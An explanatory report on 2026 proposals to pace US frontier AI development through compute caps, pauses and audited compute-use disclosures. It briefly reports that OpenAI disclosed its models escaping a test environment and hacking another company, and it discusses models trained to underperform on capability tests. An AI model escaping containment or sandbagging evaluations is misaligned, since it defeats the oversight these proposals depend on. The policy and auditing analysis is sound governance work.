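# Proposals by the AI Futures Project and Forethought to slow frontier AI development in the United States

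## What pacing means and how the proposals arose

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability, while people keep using existing AI. The term applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the second half of 2026, two research groups, the AI Futures Project and Forethought, published detailed work on how the United States could slow these companies down and whether the consequences would be acceptable. Most of their ideas target compute, the computing power of AI chips.

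### How a frontier company divides its compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, keeps a running count called *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. It measures computing power in units of one standard chip, Nvidia's H100, and divides the uses into research, training and inference. Inference means running a model after its training. External inference answers customers' requests, while internal inference serves the company's own work: coding agents for its engineers, tests of new models, and the practice attempts from which a model in training learns.

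The large final training run that produces a new model accounts for a small part of an AI company's spending on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and other research work. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, with final runs making up about 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, a rule that applied only to final runs would not cover most research spending.

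Companies rarely disclose how they split compute between research and customers. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so research was about 60% of the two combined. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses a hypothetical company with a similar balance. The company devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable, including the internal inference that supports it. Two of those 66 points are customer traffic that the company later trains on. Another 19% serves customers, 4% runs classifiers that detect misuse, 4% goes to research with little effect on capabilities, and 7% is idle as spares, downtime or newly installed racks.

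### Why AI that does AI research could speed things up

Until recently, people did every step of AI development. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how this changed at the company. From 2021 to 2023, staff wrote code by hand. Then they pasted in snippets from chatbots, and later they let agents edit whole files. Now agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. By the time of the essay, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase (Fortune, 2026), and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

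If that trend continues, AI will end up designing its own successor. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement. A better model does more of the research, the research produces a still better model, and the cycle repeats. A company can also add AI researchers by moving chips from other uses, whereas it has to find and hire human researchers. If each cycle took less time than the one before, the result would be an intelligence explosion (also called takeoff), a period of progress so fast that people might not keep up with what they were building.

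It is harder to tell whether the rounds would shorten. A lab can ship eight times as much code without learning eight times as much, and experiments need chips and time however quickly an agent writes them up. Anthropic itself wrote that "recursive self-improvement is not inevitable". But the case for pacing requires only a serious chance of such a loop and the belief that slowing down would be much harder once it had started.

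### Two definitions of pacing

The two groups define pacing slightly differently, the AI Futures Project by when AI capabilities appear and Forethought by the speed of R&D. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines it more bluntly as intervening to delay that time. In Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) defines it as "deliberately running frontier AI R&D below its maximum speed" while continuing to deploy AI.

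The two usually go together, but not always. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might slow the US only slightly or not at all overall, because companies would lose less time to failed training runs and forced pauses. If that is right, a company could ease off its research and still reach the same capability on the same day. It would then have paced in Parrack's sense but not in Lifland's, because nothing arrived later.

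The definitions also require different measurements. Research spending can be audited, though with difficulty. A delay is the time between the date a capability arrives and the date it would have arrived without the limit. The second date can't be observed, so any figure for how long a limit delays a capability has to come from a forecasting model.

Under either definition, pacing affects when developers build a certain kind of AI, unlike a permanent ban, which forbids anyone from building it. Even the harshest measure that the AI Futures Project proposed, a full stop on improving frontier models, was meant to last only until rules allowing training to resume were ready.

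Pacing would slow the development of new models while leaving existing products on sale, unlike the restrictions on model releases that Washington had been improvising that summer. Nolan (2026) recounted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access. Such restrictions limit who outside the company may use a finished model, but they don't by themselves stop the company from using that model to build the next one. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, pacing reduces capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%.

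### The July 2026 letter

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July. In June, Anthropic had called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, though it was "short on specifics", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

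In a short text, the signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the missing technical and governance tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

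The letter's signatories gave it much of its weight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did several of the company's co-founders. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, along with Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. A day later *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,171 names, and by that afternoon Nolan reported more than 1,200. The count was 1,386 on 19 September, and most of those people had signed within the first two days.

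OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had also helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies' support makes the letter less of a staff revolt than some headlines suggested. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded when ABC7 published *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

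The signatories proposed no mechanism. They did not specify a limit, what would trigger it, or who would check compliance. This probably made it easier for so many rivals to sign, and it also let readers interpret the request in quite different ways. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause", only the possibility of one later. The following month, Senator Sanders's office described the request as "a pause button" in a letter to the companies' leaders.

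Two signatories added differing comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Sutskever wrote that the idea "works only if it is done internationally", and that a bad implementation could make things worse. If Sutskever is right, the US-only proposals that followed are unlikely to work.

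The federal government has since acted on auditing, but not on the pace of AI development. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. The pledges are voluntary, and none of the published commitments limits research.

### The two groups and their four documents

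The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit that forecasts how advanced AI will develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Shortly before the letter appeared, the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for an international slowdown. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who wrote the November papers, also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

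Forethought is a research non-profit in Oxford that studies how societies might get through a transition to very powerful AI. Its earlier work includes *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on the problems that would arise if decades of progress happened in a few years.

The AI Futures Project answered the letter first, on 5 August, with what it labelled "tentative proposals for domestic AI regulation". It had spent "the better part of a week" on them. The employees had asked for an international effort, and the group's own *Plan A* also put an international deal before serious domestic regulation. In August it reversed the order, reasoning that it might be good to start with rules at home and expand them later. It also expected American limits to slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn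 from or steal. The post has four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company keeps for internal use.
2. Minimum shares of compute for approved uses, for example 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
3. A limit on which models may do AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
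4. A maximum level of risk for each company, which outside assessors would estimate and the government would enforce.

The group suggested working through the options roughly in this order, from easiest to most demanding, but choosing only one of options 2 and 3. Option 4 was its best guess at the ideal regime, but also the one it thought a government could most easily get wrong. It hoped to have a "more battle-tested proposal" within a few months.

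Forethought's essay followed on 29 October. In it, Parrack responds to the most common objection to pacing, that the US doesn't have a large enough advantage over China to slow down. Parrack argues that it does, mainly because it has about nine times as much AI compute. The essay assumes that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds, so it doesn't provide independent support for that view.

On 10 November Lifland followed up on the August post by proposing verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), regular company reports on how compute is used, which independent auditors would check. On 17 November Dean and Larsen proposed a limit that builds on those reports. It would cap capabilities research, whereas the August post had set minimums for customer service and safety work.

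The intended audience had also changed. In August the group assumed throughout that the federal government would enforce pacing, and its members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately. By November Lifland was writing that the companies should begin pacing as soon as possible, ideally with government support for auditing.

The proposals are unfinished. Lifland rated his confidence in his arguments as medium. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan. They published quickly because they thought the situation was urgent, and hoped others would help make the plan workable.

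## Limits on the share of compute used to make AI more capable

Three of the AI Futures Project's proposals restrict the share of its compute a company may use to make AI more capable: the August pause, the August minimum shares and the November cap. The comparison below applies them to Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, assuming it has 100,000 identical chips. The company initially uses 66,000 for capabilities research, including 2,000 that serve customers whose traffic it later trains on. Another 19,000 serve other customers, 4,000 run misuse classifiers, and the rest do other research or stand idle.

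This split looks roughly realistic. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The equivalent share for the hypothetical company is 79%, or 75% if the classifiers count as a cost of serving customers.

### A pause

The simplest rule in the August post requires companies to use 100% of their compute for external inference. Any chip not serving an outside customer must sit idle, which leaves no compute for training a frontier model. The AI Futures Project thought the government could begin pacing with little setup time. Such a pause is the easiest form of pacing to enforce, because auditors only need to recognise one type of work.

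For the hypothetical company, a pause would move 66,000 chips off capabilities research. If 7,000 chips stayed idle as spares, 93,000 would be available for customers and the classifiers that monitor them, compared with 25,000 before. It is uncertain whether customers would want that much. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as one interchangeable pool and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it might be stuck with unsuitable infrastructure if its needs changed. Chips without customers would earn nothing during a pause, but the pause would still work.

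The group pointed out that companies could still make progress during a pause. They might stockpile training data to use afterward, and their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. A strict pause would also stop companies' own safety experiments. The group wanted to reserve some compute for those, but didn't see a quick way to prevent companies from passing off capabilities research as safety work.

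The group has become more supportive of a pause since August, when it saw one only as a stopgap. Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He made this argument in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

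### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The second August rule would require a company to use a minimum share of its compute for outside customers, for example 70%, and another for published safety research, for example 25%. These minimums would leave 5% for everything that makes AI more capable, including training, experiments and AI researchers. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. Either minimum alone could slow a company down if it were high enough. The group combined them so that companies could keep earning revenue while doing more safety work.

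The percentages don't account for the idle chips in a real data centre. The two minimums add up to 95% of compute, but 7% of the hypothetical company's compute is idle, so it couldn't meet both even if it stopped capabilities research entirely. The rule only works if the shares apply to chips in use. In that case, 65,100 chips would serve customers, 23,250 would do safety research and 4,650 would be left for capabilities research.

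Serving customers can also help a company build its next model. For example, a small firm could buy access to the company's model, have it attempt thousands of programming tasks, grade the attempts, and sell the good ones back as training data. All of that computation would look like customer service. More simply, the company could train on its own logs of customer conversations. The group proposed that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from external inference. Without those two commitments, a company could meet a 70% minimum for external inference while using that compute to generate training data.

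A different problem with the safety minimum is that much research is useful for both safety and capabilities, and a company understands its own experiments much better than a regulator does. For instance, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and a better product. If companies could count anything they labelled as safety research toward the minimum, they would have a strong reason to apply the label broadly.

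The group therefore proposed making companies publish this work, an idea it credits to Evan Hubinger. If a company used its safety chips to find a cheaper way to train models, it would pay for the experiments and every competitor would get the method for free. It would do better to put that project into its 5% of private research and keep the advantage. The regulator then only has to check that the company published the work, and outsiders can spot the worst violations by reading it.

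I expect publication to deter most of this, but not all. A company with far more chips than its rivals might still profit from a published training method, since it can apply the method on a larger scale. Chinese companies could also read the results. The group is wary of that in a domestic slowdown, which is partly why it limits the publication rule to safety research.

Having to publish everything could also make the safety research worse. The most useful experiments may need a company's current models, training code and algorithms, which it won't want to expose. It might study older or simplified models instead, and the findings might not apply to its current ones.

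The group proposed starting the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was made public. Once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capabilities progress, the minimum could rise to 25%.

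During that first phase, the total limit could be fairly loose. With 70% of compute for customers and only 5% for safety, up to 25% would be left for capabilities research, unless the government set a higher minimum for customers.

The group also described an alternative it considered competitive. Companies could keep their safety research private while auditors checked that it was genuine and estimated how much any capabilities findings would help the company's frontier models. The government would adjust the minimum based on that estimate. This would let researchers work on current systems, but auditors would have to make the kind of judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

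Under either version, the government would test how capable each company's models were, including unreleased ones, and change the minimums if progress was too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thought auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared.

### One cap in place of two minimums

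In November, Dean and Larsen proposed capping the share of compute that a company could spend on capabilities research, for example at 15%. The company could use the rest to serve customers, run misuse classifiers or do safety research. It would not have to publish the safety research or find buyers for a fixed share of its chips.

Under the August rule, companies would agree not to train on customer data. The cap would let them train on it but count the computation that produced the data as capabilities research, which accounts for the extra 2,000 chips in the hypothetical company.

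But auditors then have to decide which work improves capabilities, a distinction the August rule tried to avoid. Dean and Larsen define such work broadly, so research that benefits both safety and capabilities counts against the cap. The next section discusses how auditors could apply this definition.

The table shows how each rule would affect the 100,000 chips. The 20% column is the plan's example. The 15% column assumes that the company divides its remaining active chips in the same proportions as in the example.

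| Use of chips | Before any rule | Pause | August minimums | 20% cap | 15% cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capabilities research | 66,000 | 0 | 4,650 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Serving customers | 19,000 | 93,000* | 65,100* | 51,000 | 55,000 |
| Misuse classifiers | 4,000 | * | * | 11,000 | 11,500 |
| Safety and other research | 4,000 | 0 | 23,250 | 11,000 | 11,500 |
| Idle | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |

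*These figures include misuse classifiers and assume enough customer demand.

The 15% cap allows more capabilities work than the August rule, which left 5% of compute for it, but less than three times as much. When the group modelled the August rule, it assumed that published safety research would help capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly, for an effective total of 10%. The November definition should count most of that spillover toward the 15%.

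All these rules take compute away from capabilities research, but one argument is that the compute for extra safety research should come from serving customers instead. Gan models a regulator who wants the lowest risk of catastrophe for a given loss of customer service. Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety work more time, whereas capabilities stay on schedule if the chips come from customers. However, slowing the research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when the research finishes.

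In Gan's main scenario, half of compute goes to capabilities research and a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slows research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. This weakens the case for a compute cap, but the result depends on the starting split. Once research takes more than about 64% of compute, taking safety compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, and Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company spends 66% on research. The risk figures come from judgements in the August post, so they are useful for comparing policies within one scenario but not for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

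### The AI Futures Model

The group uses its AI Futures Model to estimate how much delay a limit would cause. The model simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how it works. The main inputs are human labour, compute for experiments and compute for training. AI labour is partly an output, since better AI systems do more of the work.

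Human or AI coders turn ideas into experiments, which a company runs on its experiment compute. How much the company learns also depends on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and interpreting the results. Coding, experiment compute and research taste together determine how fast the company improves its software efficiency, the amount of capability it gets from each unit of training compute. Improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

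The model then multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute", which stands in for capability. To connect this to real tasks, the group extrapolates results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI tends to fail at it. As effective compute grows in the model, AI can do longer tasks, and it eventually reaches the Automated Coder milestone, at which it can do all of a company's software engineering.

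After that point, more coding labour helps less and less, because the company doesn't have enough compute to test everything its AI coders can write. Progress then depends mainly on research taste. If taste improves quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, there is an intelligence explosion. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more compute. The group's simulations include both outcomes, and in the fastest ones AI goes from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months.

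A shortage of experiment compute at that stage is the main reason to expect a cap to work. Some evidence from outside the group suggests that compute matters this much. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) responds to METR's estimate that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. A company has good reason to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive, and allowing for that brings AI's share below half.

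Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, if the hypothetical company cut the share of compute it uses for capabilities from 66% to 15% and its labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 51% of its former speed. But the cap also covers the chips that run AI researchers. If AI did all the work, labour would shrink in proportion to compute, and progress would fall to about 23% of its former speed. So the cap could have more effect as AI takes over more of the research.

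The model has serious weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. Only some of its parameters come from data, and the others are intuitive guesses. It has no separate limit on training data, so progress could be slower than it predicts. Takeoff could also be faster than predicted, because the model leaves out AI that designs better chips or automates the wider economy, as well as the possibility that companies with abundant AI labour will switch to research that needs less compute. Such a switch would also weaken a compute cap.

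The forecasts also change a lot. The December 2025 version predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI research and less because of new data. At that time Lifland's overall median for an Automated Coder was mid-2032. By August 2026 the team's medians ranged from 2027 to 2030. Kokotajlo called the model the best available for an intelligence explosion, but trusted it more on when takeoff would begin than on the speed of takeoff, on which a cap's effect heavily depends.

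METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) provides a partial check. Its model has fewer components and deliberately conservative assumptions, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Most simulations still show a very large rise in research output by 2035. Because METR's model grew out of the AI Futures Model, their agreement is limited independent evidence that AI will eventually automate research. The date still matters for pacing, because if METR's median is right, a cap that started in January 2027 would have to last almost six years before AI research was fully automated.

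### What happens when research compute falls

A cap creates a sudden drop in research compute, which the standard AI Futures Model handles badly. The model multiplies all the training compute a company has ever used by current software efficiency. Removing nine-tenths of that total overestimates the slowdown, because the company appears to lose capabilities it already has. Leaving the total unchanged underestimates the slowdown, because the model applies the gains from each new algorithm to training runs that finished years ago.

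*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* fixes this by applying new algorithms only to training done after their discovery. It compares two companies whose compute stops growing at a given milestone. One keeps what it has, and the other loses 90% of its research compute, with equal percentage cuts to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In the median simulation, the second company takes about six times as long to complete takeoff, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder milestone, the median is about five times as long.

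The slowdown is less than tenfold because a company with a tenth of the compute still does more than a tenth of the useful research. It is larger than the loss of research effort alone, because the smaller company must make up for its weaker training runs with better software, and better software is harder to find. If compute falls by a factor *f*, the post's assumptions imply that takeoff slows by

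*f*^((*a* + *b*)/(1 + *b*)),

where *a* is how strongly research effort responds to compute and *b* is how fast new improvements become harder to find. When *b* is close to zero, only the lost research effort matters. When *b* is very large, ten times less compute means progress is ten times slower.

Lowering the share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. Scaling the median result to match gives a takeoff about 3.2 times as long, with an 80% interval of roughly 2.2 to 3.8 times. In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task lasts a year and a half, so the cut would add more than three years. But the calculation assumes that neither company gets any more chips. A company under a percentage cap keeps buying them, so the actual delay would be much shorter.

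Delaying only the large training runs would slow AI progress far less than capping all capabilities research, which also slows the discovery of better algorithms. Lifland estimates that putting off a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers would spend those six weeks finding better algorithms, which they could use as soon as the run began. Lifland calls this a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a burst of progress later, or that the algorithms could leak to other companies.

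### How much delay the limits would buy

For the August rule, the AI Futures Project assumed the minimums took effect when companies reached the Automated Coder milestone. It used the 10% effective total for capabilities and ran the model with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median settings. In the model, the rule lengthened takeoff, but most of the added time came while AI was still relatively weak. In November, Dean and Larsen estimated that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would gain roughly one year. They expected a year to be too short to make AI safe and wanted to use it to set up something more durable.

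A simpler equation can be used to check whether a year is plausible. In Gan's model, the pace of progress at a given level of capability is proportional to the square root of research compute. Halving the research share therefore reduces the pace to about 71% of its original level. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces the pace to about 48%, close to the 51% from Tadepalli's formula.

The calculation also depends on how fast compute grows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at about 2.2 times a year. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year. The table applies both rates to the hypothetical company, assuming a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed and a limit that starts on the takeoff's first day.

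| Share for capabilities | Delay if compute grows 2.2x a year | Delay if compute grows 4x a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 9 months | 7 months |
| 15% | 12 months | 9 months |
| 10% (August rule with spillover) | 16 months | 12 months |
| 5% (August rule without spillover) | 24 months | 17 months |

For a 15% cap, this equation gives about the same one-year delay as the larger model. The match is limited evidence, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's own example and the November cap would start on a fixed date that could be well before takeoff. Still, the estimate doesn't seem to depend on a peculiarity of the larger model.

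The table also shows that the August rule would gain another five to eight months if published safety research didn't help capabilities at all. The group assumes 5% spillover, but the actual amount could be higher or lower. One reason to start with a small safety minimum is to find out how much spillover there is before relying on a large minimum.

### A fixed share of a growing stock

The hypothetical company uses 66,000 chips for capabilities research before the cap and 15,000 immediately after it takes effect. Under the 15% limit, it can use 66,000 again once its total stock reaches 440,000. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.2 times a year, that takes about 23 months, so if the cap began in January 2027, research compute could return to its earlier level by November 2028. If compute quadruples each year, it takes 13 months.

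The same calculation for the August rule, with its effective 10% limit, gives 29 months at the lower growth rate and 16 at the higher one. Epoch AI expects growth to slow as larger projects take longer to build. If it does, the limits would hold research below today's level for longer.

In November 2028, the company would have about 290,000 chips on capabilities research without the cap, still 4.4 times as many as with it. At any date, the capped company has as much research compute as it would have had 23 months earlier without the cap. In Gan's equation, the delay in capabilities grows towards 23 months but never exceeds it, and reaches about half of that over an 18-month takeoff.

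*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the task lengths that AI can handle. A constant cap lowers research compute once, after which it grows at the same rate as before. On this model, the company would eventually resume its old rate of progress but remain behind where it would have been without the cap. The model leaves out the possibility that software improvements alone could set off an intelligence explosion, the case the AI Futures Project worries about most.

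The group's own main objection to a constant share is that it adds time at the wrong point. The group wrote in August that "we care most about slowing down late into the intelligence explosion". Each extra month is worth more late in takeoff, because mistakes are more dangerous then and smarter AIs can help with safety research.

In Gan's equation, a cap slows progress more early in takeoff than later. With a 15% cap and compute growing 2.2 times a year, the progress that would otherwise take the first nine months of takeoff takes about 16.5 months. The next nine months' worth takes only 13.6 months, even though it includes a much larger gain in capability. A rule that AI research must use older models would tend to do the opposite, slowing progress less early and more later.

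Early delay does have some uses. If American companies can't yet protect their models from theft or distillation, keeping the models weaker for longer gives competitors less to copy. Safety research also gets more chips as the total stock grows, because its minimum share is a percentage too. With 25% of a stock growing 2.2 times a year, it would have as many chips in 15 months as capabilities research has today.

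Regulators could strengthen the cap by lowering it over time. To hold the hypothetical company at 15,000 research chips, they would have to reduce the share from 15% to 6.8% after one year and to 3.1% after two. Each cut would take more compute away from a company that had probably bought its chips expecting to use them for research. The August post allows for adjustments like this, based on how capable the models prove to be.

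Regulators could also set the limit as a fixed amount of compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, with a steeply rising tax below it and a separate cap on individual training runs to make evasion harder. A fixed limit wouldn't rise when a company bought more chips, but its effect would depend heavily on the company's size. A limit of 15,000 chips would cut the hypothetical company's capabilities research by more than three-quarters, while a rival with 20,000 chips in total, divided the same way, wouldn't have to change anything.

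## How outsiders could check a company's use of compute

A limit on capabilities research works only if someone outside the company can measure how much compute the research uses. Under the verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD) that Lifland proposed, a company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals for auditors to check. Dean and Larsen describe the steps in detail.

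### From one job to a published total

Dean and Larsen illustrate the log with a few made-up entries. The largest is a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, equivalent to running about 286 chips for two weeks. The entry lists the employee who owns the job, the type of chip, the hours, the time window, and the code and dataset. It also links to the AI agent that launched the job, if there was one, and to any jobs or agents the job started. An auditor could follow these links to work out what a long chain of automated work was for.

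For jobs that run a finished model, the company records the model, the account that sent the request, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and whether the output feeds into training. It also attaches the transcript unless it has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

The company then converts all the hours into a common unit, because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. If it counts one GB200 as 2.5 H100s, the research job comes to 240,000 H100-hours. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million H100-hours every two weeks, so this job uses about 0.7% of its total.

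The conversion ratio between two kinds of chip depends on the job. A new chip might be twice as fast as an old one at training and three times as fast at serving customers. Suppose a company does its research on 20,000 new chips and serves customers on 50,000 old ones. Research takes 44% of its compute if a new chip counts as two old ones, and 55% if it counts as three. Under the plan, companies would publish their ratios so that outsiders could redo the calculation.

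Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers decide whether each job is capabilities work. The example job counts because it trains a model on web data. The company adds the job's 240,000 hours to its capabilities total, estimates how much compute stood idle, and publishes the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes an explanation of its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

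Each report would describe about 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work. The company would pick them at random, with each project's chance of being picked in proportion to its compute. Outside researchers could then judge whether the projects were classed correctly. A project with 10% of the compute in this group would have a 96% chance of appearing in any given report. A project with 1% would have a 26% chance, but if it ran for six months, it would have a 98% chance of appearing in at least one of the 13 reports from that period.

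Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements have consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or direct regulation. Executives and board members who might be liable for the numbers would probably have them checked internally first. Starting in California could also help the format spread. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state's choices in implementing SB 53 affect AI governance elsewhere.

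### What the published categories mean

| Category | What it includes | Would a cap limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, making or filtering data, and the internal inference that supports this work | Yes |
| Customer traffic used for training | Customer requests and answers that the company later trains on, directly or after paraphrasing them | Yes |
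| Serving customers | All other use by customers, through websites, desktop apps or their own software | No |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that monitor use of the company's AI for misuse | No |
| Non-capabilities research | Research, including safety tests, with minimal effect on capabilities | No |
| Idle compute | Spare chips, downtime and new racks that the company hasn't started using | No |

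Internal inference has no row of its own because it can serve different purposes. Using a coding agent to help build the next model counts as capabilities research, but using the same agent to run a safety test may not.

Customer traffic is hard to report on time because a company might serve a request in July, publish July's figures, and then decide in October to train on that request. It would then have to correct the July report or count the hours toward October. Either approach could work if every company used the same one.

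Idle chips matter less for a cap than for the August minimums. If 7% of a company's chips are idle, a cap of 15% of all its compute allows it to use about 16% of its active chips for capabilities research.

### What counts as capabilities work

The hardest part of VCAD is deciding which research counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen admit that their broad definition isn't precise, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute outside that category.

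On 17 November, Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed a fuller definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They wanted AI progress to slow substantially if regulators restricted the work the definition covers, even if companies changed or relabelled their activities in response. They also wanted reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a job, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

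Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all these conditions. They still exempt some work, because companies can then use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Besides outside access, they exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If auditors found either of these too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping that exemption, so that the work would count as capabilities work.

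They would rather count harmless work as capabilities (a false positive) than let work that speeds up AI progress go uncounted (a false negative). A false negative undermines the purpose of the limit, while a false positive makes the limit somewhat stricter than intended, and the company can still do the work within its capabilities allowance. Companies also have good reason to point out false positives, which use up that allowance, but little reason to report false negatives.

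This preference has a drawback for safety research. Under a tight cap, safety work that also improves capabilities would compete for chips with work that has a much clearer commercial payoff. A company might reasonably choose safety projects that are less useful but easier to exempt.

Westover and Sheffield also treat jobs that use a tiny share of compute as negligible. How these jobs are classified matters little, so auditors can concentrate on the large ones.

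Their principles would probably give these results for four borderline jobs:

| Job | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a finished model will help users make a biological weapon | Non-capabilities | The test serves a narrow safety purpose and doesn't improve the model |
| Developing a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably | Capabilities | The method may improve safety, but it also makes models more useful |
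| Building a spreadsheet add-in around an existing model | Non-capabilities | This is narrow product work, and the model itself stays the same |
| Trying out a new training idea for an hour on one chip | Capabilities, but a mistake hardly matters | The idea could be important, but the job uses almost no compute |

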